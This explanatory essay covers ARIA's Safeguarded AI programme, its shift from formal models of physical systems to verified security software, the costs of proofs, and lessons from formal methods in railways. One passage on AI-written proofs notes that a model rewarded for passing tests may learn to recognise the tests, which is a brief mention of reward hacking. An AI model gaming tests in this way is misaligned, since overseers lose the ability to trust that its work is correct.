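One of the nine pilots, SAILS, studied drug supply chains and was led by the chief executive and chief technology officer of the start-up HASH. Dalrymple's former programme reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. The team is now working with industrial partners on tools that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. ARIA gives no figure for what a customer has saved or would pay.

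An invented example suggests why such a project needs so many interviews. Suppose a hospital uses at most 30 doses of a drug a week, and deliveries take at most four weeks. If it reorders as soon as its stock falls to 120 doses, it can't run out before the delivery arrives. The proof takes one line, but it depends on the four-week limit being right. If a factory closes and a delivery takes six weeks, the hospital could be without the drug for two of them. It could reorder at 180 doses instead, but if it normally uses only 10 a week, the extra 60 are six weeks' supply and some may expire. To choose between four weeks and six, somebody has to learn about factories, customs and lorries, and keep learning as suppliers change.

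SAGEflex, the pilot on household energy, produced useful controllers that still broke the voltage limit. Calling either pilot a failure would be unfair, since ARIA had asked the teams only to prepare for a demonstration. ARIA then cancelled the next phase, so nobody found out whether a formal model of a supply chain or a local grid would have paid for itself.

### How the plan changed

ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of the programme first. It had planned to give a single £18m grant to a non-profit organisation, with applications due by 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published that November, Dalrymple explained that he had come to expect he would probably choose nobody, because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that they would soon have most of the abilities he wanted the new team to develop. When he mentioned this to ARIA's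 chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?", and they stopped it.

Dalrymple also named a formally verified firewall as the new favourite for the programme's first demonstration. A firewall decides which messages may pass between a network and the outside world. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent messages over their own wires but now often use the Internet, where far more people can attack them.

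Early in 2026, Dalrymple's programme cancelled the second phase of physical projects as well. The existing pilots could finish, and ARIA considered extending a few. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had written the reply to critics of guaranteed safe AI, took over from him. In May she published a second thesis that made cybersecurity the initial focus, and a £20m call for proposals followed the same month.

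ARIA's main reason was the speed of AI progress. Dalrymple told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Better AI helps software more than physical systems, although ARIA didn't argue this itself. AI reduces the work of writing a model more than the work of measuring the world, and a program's source code is already there to read. AI can also help to model a grid, so faster progress could have been a reason to persist with physical systems too, but a weaker one.

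Dalrymple also wanted results sooner, and he pointed out that feedback is much faster in information technology. Someone can attack a firewall the day it is finished, while an operator might wait years to learn whether a proof had prevented an accident at a water plant.

AI models were getting better at attacking software, which made the work more urgent. In its May call, Dalrymple's former programme cited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, governments and companies around the world shut down websites that October after AI models found critical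 flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use.

The last reason was political. The programme had originally hoped to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. In its second thesis, it judged timely international agreement less likely and turned to making society more resilient. ARIA also no longer expected dangerous AI systems to stay out of general circulation.

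This political change makes a world model's standalone value more important. If governments had required gatekeepers, AI companies would have had to pay for world models whether or not anyone else wanted them. Without that requirement, each model needs other buyers.

ARIA didn't say that the physical models were too hard to build. They may have been, but ARIA stopped before anyone could test this.

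### Modelling an attacker who can send anything

Suppose a server lets users check their connection by sending a word and its length, and then sends the word back. A user would normally send "hello" and the number 5, but an attacker can send "hello" and the number 500. If the program doesn't check the length, it copies 500 characters from its memory, starting with the word, so the attacker also receives the 495 characters stored after it, perhaps including somebody's password. The Heartbleed flaw, which affected a large share of secure websites in 2014, worked in much this way. A programmer can fix it by adding one line that rejects any message whose stated length is greater than its real length.

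A verifier can then prove that no message will make the program reveal its memory. The model of the attacker is as loose as possible because it allows every sequence of characters, so nobody has to study how hackers behave or worry that they will behave differently next year. In the water tank example, a looser model left the owner with a smaller range of usable temperatures, but here honest users lose nothing because their messages still get through.

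On this basis, Dalrymple's former programme argues that defenders should naturally have the advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks carried out only by sending bits through wires. Today a defender has to protect every entry point because an attacker needs only one. If a proof covers every input, the attacker has no input left to exploit.

That conclusion depends on the specification covering everything that matters. For example, a program might check a four-letter code one letter at a time and stop at the first wrong letter. An engineer could prove that it accepts only the correct code, and someone guessing blindly might need 26⁴ = 456,976 attempts. But the program takes slightly longer to reject a guess if the first letter is right, so an attacker with an accurate clock can find the code one letter at a time, in at most 4 × 26 = 104 attempts. The proof is still valid, but the specification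 didn't cover timing.

The proof also assumes that the machine runs the code correctly. A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, can add a flaw. ARIA notes that processor makers usually describe their instructions only in prose, in documents hundreds of pages long, and two chips may implement different interpretations of the same passage. Researchers are still working out how to describe what happens when several parts of a processor use the same memory at once. So software has a world model, but parts of it are unfinished. However, people designed the compilers and processors it describes, and can often change a part that is hard to model.

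ARIA's definition of pure cyber excludes attacks in which someone tricks an employee, exploits a badly configured system, tampers with a supplier's product or measures a device's physical emissions. ARIA cites estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of that cost would remain even if every program came with a perfect proof.

### What ARIA asked for in 2026

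A hypothetical water company illustrates the new criteria. It uses WireGuard, a program that encrypts traffic between approved devices, to connect its engineers to its pumps. A separate control program tells each device which others it may talk to. The call from Dalrymple's former programme lists a verified version of this control program among its example targets.

ARIA wanted targets at choke-points, and the control program is one because it determines which connections are allowed. ARIA preferred components that many organisations could reuse, and plenty of companies run similar networks. It also wanted a credible route to adoption, which is easier here because the company could install the new control program without replacing its pumps. The team also had to be able to state a meaningful security specification, its assumptions, and everything the proof relies on but doesn't verify.

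A first specification might require that the control program never list a device that lacks permission. That wouldn't rule out a device connecting to a pump after losing permission. For example, if the company ends a contractor's access to a pump on Friday, the program removes the contractor's tablet from its list at once. But if the pump has lost its link to the control program, it still has Thursday's settings, and whoever holds the tablet can still connect to it.

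The team could make every permission expire after an hour unless the control program renews it. But a pump that loses its link for longer than that would then shut out everyone, including the engineer who needs to repair it. Engineers and security staff may well disagree about whether that is worse than leaving outdated permissions in force. ARIA lists out-of-date settings among the attacks that such a system should resist, so it had seen this problem. It treats the issuing of identities as a trusted input, so the proof won't help if the company registers a thief's laptop by mistake.

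The 2024 and 2026 calls differ in more than their subject:

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Physical operations, such as grids and clinical trials | Security-critical software |
| Role of AI | To control the system or advise its operators | To help write the software and its proofs |
| Value | Billions of pounds in total | A large reduction in risk, through choke-points and reuse |
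| What makes modelling feasible | Known science and predictable behaviour | A specification that a team can state and a machine can check |
| Series of problems | Test problems, from simple to complex | Often a "tractability ladder", with early targets that are useful in themselves |
| Comparison | Current practice | Attacks by an independent team |
| Publication | Teams own their models | Teams own the software but must publish specifications and proofs |

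The second thesis also set a financial target for applications of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. This is closer to the earlier target than it looks, because £300m a year for ten years is £3bn.

The most useful addition is the tractability ladder, a series of increasingly ambitious targets whose early steps are useful on their own. ARIA's example for SSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote computers, begins with the parts that read incoming messages and check who is logging in. A more ambitious version adds the part that lets one connection carry several conversations. Verifying the login check is worthwhile even if the team goes no further, because a mistake there could let a stranger in. The 2024 test problems were supposed to get harder in a similar way, but nobody expected to sell solutions to the easy ones. ARIA says that ideal targets will often have a ladder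 but doesn't require one, and a stricter funder could insist that the first step has a buyer.

The preference for reuse has a drawback, as with the ten water companies that could share a model. If flaws in a free program cost each of 5,000 organisations £500 a year, a £3m verified replacement that removed them would repay its cost in about 14 months. But no single organisation would spend £3m to save £500 a year, and the volunteers who maintain a free program have nothing to gain financially. Public money is therefore easiest to justify for choke-points with many users, but success there also gives the least evidence about whether customers would pay.

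ARIA makes its own case with much bigger numbers. It cites a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020, and concludes that a robust defence against pure cyberattacks would be worth at least £1 trillion a year. Even if that is right, we still don't know who would pay for such a defence, but it suggests that a public funder needs only a very small share of the benefit to justify £20m.

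### What verified software has cost, and who has paid

The precedent that ARIA cites most often is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its engineers put verified software into working vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a pilot, and professional attackers tried to take control of them. The verified components withstood the attacks, according to the second thesis of the programme that Dalrymple founded.

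One of those components was seL4, a microkernel, which is a small program at the core of an operating system that keeps the other programs apart. If an attacker takes over the helicopter's camera software, for example, the microkernel should stop her from reaching the flight controls. The engineers didn't have to verify the camera software, which is why a small proof can protect a large system. They also didn't have to prove anything about the weather or the rotor blades, because the proofs were only about software.

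These proofs were expensive. Dalrymple's former programme estimates that the work on seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about one and a half lines per person per working day. At an assumed £200,000 per person-year, that would cost £5.4m, the same as ARIA's budget for all the 2024 pilots. At the same rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because proof work has usually grown faster than the size of the program.

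CompCert, a compiler with a proof that the translated program behaves like the original, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. The proof addresses a gap in the trusted base, since a flawed compiler can produce a program that lacks the properties proved about its source code. CompCert is also a good example of reuse, because it can protect any program compiled with it.

HACMS ended years ago, and most software still comes without proofs. ARIA gives the obvious explanation, that proofs are expensive. But software companies also rarely pay for the harm their mistakes do to customers, so they might not have bought proofs even at a much lower price. AI can make proofs cheaper, but it can't make companies pay for that harm.

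Cloud computing is a partial exception, because one company runs the software, sells the service and loses business if customers stop trusting it. Amazon Web Services has for years used automated reasoning to check its customers' access policies. A customer writes a policy that sets who may read its files, Amazon translates the policy into logic, and a solver searches for a request from an outsider that the policy would allow. For example, if a policy admits "anyone in the finance team, or anyone connecting from the office", the solver would find that a visitor using the office network can read the accounts. If the solver finds no such request, none exists, because the search covers every possible request.

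Amazon also spent four years rewriting the program that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud, using a language in which programmers prove that their code meets its specification. Its engineers reported that the new version, introduced in 2024, was three times as fast as the old one. Proofs can help make software faster because engineers are less afraid to use a faster version when they can prove that it gives the right answers.

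This is probably the best evidence that a formal model of software can have standalone value, since Amazon pays for the work with its own money. But Amazon can spread the cost over an enormous number of customers, so its experience may not apply to the maker of a small firewall.

### When AI writes the program and the proof

In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues measured how well AI could reduce this cost. They collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked ordinary language models to write programs that met them, along with any proof the verifier needed, a task they called "vericoding". Dalrymple's former programme reports that the models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs more of it written out, which may explain some of the difference.

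A low success rate matters less here than it would for ordinary code, because the verifier rejects every failure and the model can safely try again. Tests alone can let a faulty program through. If each attempt at a Lean task had an independent 27% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 96% of the time. In practice, a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, so the real figure would be lower.

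The benchmark leaves out two of the hardest parts of a real project. Each task came with its specification, but someone building a firewall has to write one. A real component also has many pieces that must work together, and an AI that can write each piece may not be able to build the whole component.

A later project came closer to real use. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's essay introducing the £20m call, describes how the organisation that develops Lean used AI to make a new version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The new version came with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original data. This guarantee is useful, but it would also hold for a program that didn't compress anything, so someone still has to check that the files get smaller and that other programs can read them.

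Dalrymple expects AI companies to want verification problems for training. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to recognise the tests, but it can't satisfy a proof checker that way, because a proof has to cover every case. These companies could become paying users of the programme's tools, though that wouldn't make a verified firewall more valuable to a water company.

AI also improves security without formal proofs, because defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws and then fix them. Suppose a program has 50 serious flaws, and each search by the best available AI finds 60% of those that remain. If the company fixes what each search finds, the program will have on average about half a flaw left after five searches. The company might reasonably decide that this is good enough and spend its money elsewhere.

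But the next AI may find flaws that the current one can't, and each update to the program may add new ones. An attacker with a better model could break into a program that had passed every search. A proof rules out whole classes of flaws however clever the attacker is, as long as the specification and the trusted base are right. So proofs are most useful for small, rarely changed components that many people attack. For a website that its owners redesign every month, repeated searches are probably the better choice.

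### Eight projects and no results yet

In the May call, ARIA expected to fund three to six teams at about £2.5m to £3.5m each. By late November 2026, Dalrymple's former programme had announced eight projects and £22m in funding. The projects include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA had not reported any results by then. The call remains open, and the programme now reviews proposals every quarter.

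Once results start, they should come quickly, because the call has each team work in eight-week sprints. The team builds and verifies something for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing what happened and choosing the next target. The red team can watch the work throughout, so it doesn't have to spend its week learning how the system works.

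ARIA expects a typical team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each sprint. Over seven sprints, that is up to £1.4m, about half of a typical grant. Three people working for 15 months provide less than four person-years of labour. To verify something as difficult as seL4 in that time, they would have to work about seven times as fast as the team that verified seL4, so even one such success would be good evidence that AI had reduced the labour that verification takes.

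A successful attack will show what the specification or the trusted base left out, but a week without a break-in will be much weaker evidence that nothing was missed, since the OpenBSD flaw went unnoticed for 27 years. The projects also may not show how much the proofs added, because ARIA's criteria for targets don't include a comparison with current practice. ARIA could find out by having the red team also spend a week attacking an unverified program that does the same job and has already been through several AI searches.

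### Was software the right choice or the easy one?

Secure software does well on the tests for a first domain if the buyer wants to verify one component:

| Test | One verified component | An organisation's whole security |
|---|---|---|
| Known science | Pass for most programs; some processor behaviour lacks a formal description | Doubtful, because it depends on how people behave |
| Predictable over the period that matters | Pass, though programs that run in parallel are harder | Doubtful, because attackers invent new tricks |
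| Clear boundary | Pass if attackers can only send data | Fail, because of phishing, suppliers and stolen devices |
| Agreed specification | Pass for narrow rules, such as who may log in | Often fails, because security conflicts with convenience |
| Useful before verifier-gated AI | Pass, as at Amazon | Some use for individual policies |
| Simple and complex versions | From a login check to all of SSH | Few |
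| Drift | None until someone updates the software | Fast, as staff and equipment change |
| Baseline | Testing, review and AI searches, which are improving fast | The same, plus staff training |

This supports the view that ARIA corrected a mistake. Software has buyers today, the model of the attacker takes almost no work to build, and a team can learn within weeks whether it has left something out. When a program is too hard to verify, engineers can often rewrite it, just as chip designers can change a chip. ARIA originally objected that people already thought verified software was possible and valuable, but someone looking for standalone value should want a domain where that is true.

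A less flattering interpretation is that ARIA moved to a field that avoids the hardest question, which is whether anyone can find bounds on the physical world that are both true and tight enough to use. Critics such as Dickson doubted it. Dickson had already accepted that verified software was worth having on the way to Mars, so a verified firewall wouldn't change his mind. The 2024 call was meant to answer this kind of doubt and to show that guaranteed AI is worth more to operators than ordinary AI. Neither question has been answered yet, and the new projects mostly use AI to write proofs instead of putting AI behind a gate.

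Starting with software was a sound decision, but it doesn't show whether the approach works for grids or supply chains. ARIA could justify that broader claim only by returning to physical systems, as the second thesis says it intends to do. Dalrymple's former programme is still considering another applications call in 2027, but the programme is due to end that December. A physical project that began that summer would have about six months, half the time ARIA gave the pilots just to prepare. In the meantime, ARIA could publish the pilots' models, their test problems and the operators' estimates of what better models would be worth, so that another funder doesn't have to repeat the 80 interviews.

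## Whether success in one domain leads to the next

ARIA wants to return to physical systems after software. Its verified software will help only if it makes a formal model of a power grid or a supply chain cheaper to build, or makes somebody more willing to pay for one. A model that pays for itself is worth having even if it doesn't lead to others. But a funder who cares about AI safety wants models of many domains, so she is counting on transfer, the savings that work in one domain brings to the next.

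### Four things that could carry over

Suppose the invented water company has finished its £6m formal model, and a gas company now wants one too. Tools, models, skilled people and acceptance could each carry over, and each needs its own evidence:

| What carries over | Example at the gas company | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The same modelling language and verifier | The team spends fewer hours per proof than a similar team without the tools | Both companies installed the same software |
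| Models | The description of a valve | The team saves more time by reusing it than it spends adapting it | The two models look alike |
| Skilled people | An engineer who changes jobs | Her new team gets useful results sooner than a team of beginners | Many people took a course |
| Acceptance | A regulator that has already accepted a proof about water | The gas regulator accepts a proof instead of a test, and asks for less extra evidence | Officials praise the water project |

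A fair test of transfer would compare the gas company's costs with those of another gas company that starts in the same year without the water company's help. Spending less than the water company did wouldn't be enough to show transfer, because the gas company's project starts later, with faster computers and better AI, and would probably have cost less anyway.

It also matters whether savings compound. Ten separate £6m models cost £60m. If the tools from the first model make each of the other nine 20% cheaper, the total falls to £49m. If every new model makes the next one a further 20% cheaper, the total is £27m, and the tenth model costs only £0.8m. Anyone who expects success in a first domain to lead to success in one domain after another is assuming that savings compound, and one cheap second project is not much evidence that they do.

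### Railway signalling since 1989

History gives a strong reason to doubt the strategy of starting in one domain and expanding to others. Chipmakers have paid for proofs since the 1990s, and the Paris metro operator, RATP, started even earlier, but neither field has produced anything like a general model of the world. Formal models of hospitals and supply chains are still not common, though we would expect them to be by now if success in one field led to others.

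Railways are a good place to look for the reasons, because the same companies have used the same methods for decades and have written about them. RATP began with SACEM, a system that controls the speed of trains on a busy suburban line. Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, reports that people began to worry about its software, which was more than 60,000 lines long. RATP had the finished code modelled with the help of the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. The modellers found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which RATP corrected before the system started carrying passengers in 1989.

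ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, add that SACEM saved Paris from building another line, at an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of that saving belongs to the speed-control system. Formal methods deserve credit for it only if RATP would otherwise have delayed SACEM or not used it at all.

RATP then asked for Abrial's newer approach, the B method, on line 14, its first fully automatic metro line. In B, engineers first state what a program must achieve, then add detail in steps until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. At each step, the tool lists proof obligations, which are statements that must be true for the more detailed version to meet the requirements of the previous one.

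For example, the specification might say that whenever the brake is off, the train can still stop before the next obstacle. If the brakes slow the train by at least 1 metre per second every second, a train moving at v metres a second needs at most v²/2 metres to stop. The detailed program looks up this distance in a table with an entry for every 5 metres a second. If it rounds speeds up, it treats a train at 17 metres a second as moving at 20 and allows 200 metres. The train needs only 144.5, so the proof succeeds. If the program rounds to the nearest entry, it treats the train as moving at 15 and allows 112.5 metres, so the train could hit the obstacle. The proof then fails, and the programmer finds the mistake before any train runs. The proof would not reveal that wet rails had weakened the brakes, because it assumes how quickly they slow the train.

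Line 14 opened in October 1998. Its safety-critical software took over 115,000 lines of B and produced 27,800 proof obligations, of which 8.1% needed a person's help. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, puts that manual work at 7.1 person-months, or about 16 proofs per working day. The developers did not unit-test the safety-critical parts, though they did test how the parts worked together.

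*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presented the project as a success a year after the opening. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that nobody found a bug in the proved software after the proofs were complete, either in tests or in service. Lecomte's company, ClearSy, develops the main B tool, Atelier B, and he is one of ter Beek's co-authors. The record is impressive, but much of it comes from people with a stake in the method.

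### What carried over from one railway to another

The automatic shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport came next, and its software also used B. Its model had 183,000 lines, 59% more than line 14's, but only 3.3% of its 43,610 proof obligations needed manual work. That is about 1,440 manual proofs, 36% fewer than the 2,250 for line 14. Better tools and more experienced people should produce such a drop, although some of the extra lines may have been easier to prove.

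Siemens adapted the line 14 approach for the Canarsie Line in New York, where trains with and without the new equipment shared the tracks. Its team concluded that the software had cost less overall, including certification, than conventional development would have. This is the supplier's own assessment, and ter Beek and colleagues give no figures for it.

The best evidence for reusing a model comes from two later projects in New York. ClearSy used Event-B, a version of the method that covers whole systems instead of just their software, to model how new signalling would prevent collisions and derailments. For the second project, it kept large parts of the first model even though the equipment that controls the switches was different. Lecomte and colleagues report that this halved the effort. The models could be reused because they described what each piece of equipment had to guarantee and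 left out how it worked. Each was one or two pages long, so non-experts could read them.

Tools also carried over to interlockings, the systems that keep a signal at red until the route beyond it is safe. A station with 40 switches has about a trillion combinations of switch positions, and in the 1990s researchers could verify only small stations. But whether two routes can conflict may depend on only 8 of those switches, which have 256 combinations, so researchers learned to have their tools ignore the rest. Toolmakers also let signalling engineers describe a station in their own terms, as a track plan and a table of routes, which software turned into a formal model.

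RATP tried one of these tools alongside its usual tests on line 3bis in 2009, then adopted it for interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Railways in Sweden, Norway, Britain and North America have used tools from the same company. So all four kinds of transfer have happened between railways.

### Why so little left the railways

ClearSy tried hard to bring B into other industries, but Lecomte and colleagues report that industrial software written in B has stayed within a narrow range of railway uses since 1994. ClearSy worked with the chipmaker STMicroelectronics to develop a circuit from a specification by proof. The circuit passed its tests, but the approach found no market. Engineers had to describe the chip dozens of times in increasing detail, one model went through 190 versions, and only ClearSy's best people could do the work.

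ClearSy used Event-B without step-by-step refinement for Peugeot's car diagnostics and for a military vehicle, because the full method would have produced models too big for people to handle. That work mainly exposed ambiguities in existing documents, and ClearSy eventually abandoned the approach. Other potential customers said they didn't hire people with PhDs, or that a method for trains on a track wouldn't work for planes, which move in three dimensions.

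In the authors' experience, companies adopt formal methods only if a standard requires them, a customer insists, or the method makes some process about ten times faster. In the first two cases, success depends on an institution with authority over one industry. For example, the European standard for railway software has recommended formal methods for the most safety-critical systems since 2001, and its successor strongly recommends them at every safety level, but neither standard gives a hospital a reason to adopt them.

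ClearSy did win work in smart cards, which hold keys and payment details on a small chip. An earlier version of the security standard required formal methods from level 5+, but the next version required them only from level 6+. When a certificate becomes easier to earn, even a seller of good proofs loses some of the customers who buy them for certification.

Even within the railway industry, companies can lose their skills in formal methods. Ter Beek and colleagues have seen large manufacturers buy smaller ones and impose a single software development process, which sometimes ended the smaller company's use of formal methods. They report this from personal experience because nobody has documented it. They also suspect that formal methods clearly failed in some railway projects, but they know of no published account of such a failure. The literature therefore probably overstates both how well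 the methods worked and how widely they spread.

The history supports much of the objection. A proof about one metro line reduced the work needed for the next one, but moving between metro lines is more like moving between two processors than from processors to power grids. The railway historians also conclude that the sector's standards offer no concrete lesson on bringing formal methods into other industries.

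### What surveys say about costs and second uses

In 2009, Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues surveyed 62 industrial projects that used formal methods in *Verification and Formal Methods*. People who had worked on the projects provided the data for all but six, so the answers are detailed, but these people were judging their own work. The projects included smart cards, aircraft and a Dutch storm barrier, so formal methods were not confined to one industry.

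*Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a review of projects by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, lists moving from a first use of formal methods to a second among the remaining challenges. If this step is hard for organisations that already have the tools and a trained team, success can't be expected to spread automatically to an unrelated industry.

Experts are more optimistic about returns. Of the 130 formal-methods specialists surveyed in Garavel (2020), 58.5% thought that formal methods pay off in the medium and long term, 12.3% only in the long term, and 15% immediately, according to ter Beek and colleagues. Another 2.3% saw no return. People who had tried formal methods and given up would be less likely to be in such a group. A water company also can't learn from the survey how many years "medium term" means.

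Practitioners may be getting more interested in formal methods. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, found that professionals in Europe and North America increasingly intend to use them. But the obstacles people name are familiar. In a survey of 31 people at nine aerospace organisations, the main barriers were education, software tools and the industrial environment. A European railway project found that the biggest obstacle was how long the methods take to learn, and that they had a reputation for being too difficult for "ordinary engineers".

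Cost-benefit analyses are rare even in railways. The only one ter Beek and colleagues know of covers the messages two control centres exchange when a train passes from one area to the next. In *The 4SECURail case study on rigorous standard interface specifications*, Belli, Fantechi and colleagues describe how the team built about 53 versions of a model of this exchange. The analysts estimated benefits at five times the cost to the track owner. They could observe the modelling cost as it happened, but had to estimate future benefits from other sources.

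The largest benefit was time saved by passengers. A track owner can't easily charge for that time, so the model could be a poor investment for its buyer even if its benefits to the public far exceeded its cost.

A different study compared one industrial project with 13 similar ones and reported that it had fewer defects and higher productivity. Those 13 projects had also used formal methods, so the result can't show whether formal methods work better than ordinary development, which is what a new buyer needs to know.

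### Would a shared language make proofs easier to reuse?

One reply to the historical objection is that the earlier builders weren't trying to help other industries. They wanted reuse within their own products. Alstom and Siemens reused as much as they could from one metro to the next, and Alstom's system now runs on over 100 metro lines. Yet Alstom, Siemens, Thales and General Electric each ended up with a separate tool for checking configuration data, the files that give standard software the locations of a particular line's signals and slopes. Of the 32 tools that ter Beek and colleagues list, 13 are not publicly available.

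The second thesis of the programme that Dalrymple founded describes a different approach. Existing modelling languages each suit one kind of system, such as a chemical process that changes smoothly or a program that moves in steps. ARIA is funding a common foundation in which people could model all of these systems and combine the models, along with a library of results about when models can be joined. The tools are open-source or permissively licensed by default. The thesis compares the most ambitious version of this foundation to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis for the database language SQL.

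A shared modelling language could spread to nearly every industry, as SQL did, without supplying the models themselves. A gas company that adopted it would still need a model of its pipes, just as a hospital that installs a database still has to collect its own patient records.

Being able to combine proofs would help more directly. The thesis cites work by Capucci and Myers (2026) on doing this with Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from where it should be. If engineers can show that its value keeps shrinking, they know the system will settle.

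In a simplified example, two pumping stations feed the same water main. On its own, each station halves its pressure error every minute, but it also picks up as much as 30% of the other's error. The team at each station proves that if both errors are at most 1 bar now, its own station's error will be at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 bar in a minute. Together, the two statements show that the larger error shrinks by at least a fifth every minute, so after ten minutes it is at most about 0.11 bar. Neither team has to read the other's model. Each proof relies on what the other proves, but the argument isn't circular, because each statement about the next minute depends only on the current minute.

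Now suppose each station picks up 60% of the other's error. The sum is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the errors can grow by 10% a minute and more than double in eight minutes. Valid proofs that each station is stable by itself therefore don't prove that the two are stable together. Somebody also has to measure how strongly the stations affect each other, which neither team's model includes.

This simple rule is also conservative. If one station picks up 60% and the other 20%, the rule can't be used to approve the pair, although their errors would die away. More sophisticated methods can handle such cases, but no method can account for an effect that both teams leave out. For example, a proof about power swings in Spain would have left out voltage.

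Composition mainly helps people combine models of connected things into bigger ones, such as models of pumping stations into a model of a water network. It can't turn a proof about a processor into a proof about a reservoir. But a modern waterworks contains a processor, a control program, a network connection and pumps. If someone has already verified the processor and the program, the water company's engineers can use those proofs in their own and concentrate on the pumps.

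This is the best argument for starting with chips or software and expanding from there. ARIA's thesis sets out roughly that route, from software to code verified against hardware and then to systems that control physical equipment. Engineers would still have to build the physical part of the model, where the least earlier work carries over.

Open specifications could help too, even where nobody can reuse the model. If a water company published its rule that a pump must shut down within two seconds of a leak alarm, a gas engineer could see what the rule assumes about the alarm and copy or improve it. European railways are publishing standard descriptions of how signalling equipment from different makers should communicate, partly so that they can switch suppliers. Their reason has nothing to do with AI, so the practice might continue without a research grant.

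### Building the tools first

If tools carry over better than models do, a funder could skip the first domain and pay for tools. ARIA has moved a long way in this direction. It put the £18m it had set aside for machine learning into tooling, and by May 2026 it had allocated all the tooling funding.

The railways offer evidence for both strategies. Much of the progress on interlockings came from general-purpose logic solvers. ProB was designed to check specifications, and it became the basis for validating configuration data after its developers adapted it to large data sets. In both cases, general tools made formal work in a particular domain much easier.

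RATP and its partners built Atelier B as an industrial tool because they had a metro to open, and it improved as they used it. Meanwhile, a series of European research projects produced Rodin, a more general tool for Event-B. In 2008, engineers certifying a smart-card chip found that Rodin couldn't yet handle their model, which had 17 levels of detail, so they added Event-B support to Atelier B instead.

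A tool that nobody has used on a real job probably has weaknesses like this that its makers don't know about. Lecomte and colleagues advise people to learn one application area very well and find even a tiny use for their method there. This suggests giving toolmakers a demanding customer from the start, though it doesn't rule out public money for tools.

The financial case for tools depends on how many models people will build with them. Suppose a £10m set of tools cuts the cost of a £6m model by 40%. Each model saves £2.4m, so the tools pay for themselves with the fifth one. But if half of the £6m goes on measurements and meetings, and the tools cut only the other half by 40%, each model saves £1.2m and the tools don't pay for themselves until the ninth. A funder who has no evidence that nine customers exist is taking a large risk, and a first domain is a way to find out whether there is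 at least one.

The tools will also need maintenance after the programme ends in December 2027, and the programme's thesis lists maintaining an open-source commons among its unsolved problems. A company that depends on a tool every day has a reason to pay for its upkeep, which is another advantage of having a domain early.

### If AI can write the model

Cheap AI might seem to make this planning unnecessary. If an AI can write a formal model in an afternoon, a team doesn't need to reuse an old one to save money, or to choose which domain to model first.

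Suppose, with invented figures, that a model of a waterworks and a model of a software component each cost £6m today, and that AI cuts the cost of writing models and proofs by 90%:

| | Waterworks today | Waterworks with AI | Software today | Software with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and proofs | £3m | £0.3m | £5.5m | £0.55m |
| Measurements, agreement and approval | £3m | £3m | £0.5m | £0.5m |
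| Total | £6m | £3.3m | £6m | £1.05m |

The two domains cost the same before AI, but afterwards the waterworks costs about three times as much as the software. If AI reduces only the cost of writing, the choice of a first domain matters more, and the best candidates are those that need little work besides writing.

A funder could have AI draft rough models of twenty domains for less than it once cost to study one, then continue with the few that look useful. This is a good idea because even a poor draft can show which measurements a model would need. But each operator still has to share its records and its engineers' time, and few will do that for a draft that will probably be dropped.

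Checking a metro line's configuration data used to take people more than six months, because they had to compare about 100,000 items with 1,000 rules. Formal tools do this in minutes, but engineers still have to write the rules, and others have to review and test them. Lecomte and colleagues had developed more than 2,500 rules when they wrote, and the French national railway expected to need another 2,500. The data also kept changing, because a line as built differs from its drawings and engineers may alter it again after testing it on site.

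An error in such data can be dangerous even if the software is perfect. In December 2019, a high-speed train crossed a switch near La Milesse in western France at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100. The signalling system had displayed a limit of 170 because somebody had set its data incorrectly. A formal check could have compared the displayed limit with the recorded shape of the switch. If that record had also been wrong, finding the error would have required inspecting the track.

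AI can make some measurements cheaper, for instance by reading old maintenance reports or working out which pipe to inspect. But it can't find a corroded pipe's thickness in the reports if nobody recorded it. Sensors and site visits still cost money, and some data takes time to collect, such as how a network behaves in a cold winter.

An AI can quickly suggest ten shut-down rules for a gas network and explain who would lose supply under each, but the company, its customers and the regulator still have to agree on one. ARIA is funding research into how groups can reach such decisions. That may shorten the discussion, but the people who bear the risk will expect to take part in it.

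Language models could even make the agreement worse. ter Beek and colleagues want to use them to translate railway requirements into formal rules, but warn that the models still perform poorly in specialised fields and that people tend to trust well-written output that is wrong. A committee might approve a polished draft without the debate a clumsy one would have prompted. Companies would then have more specifications, each less carefully considered.

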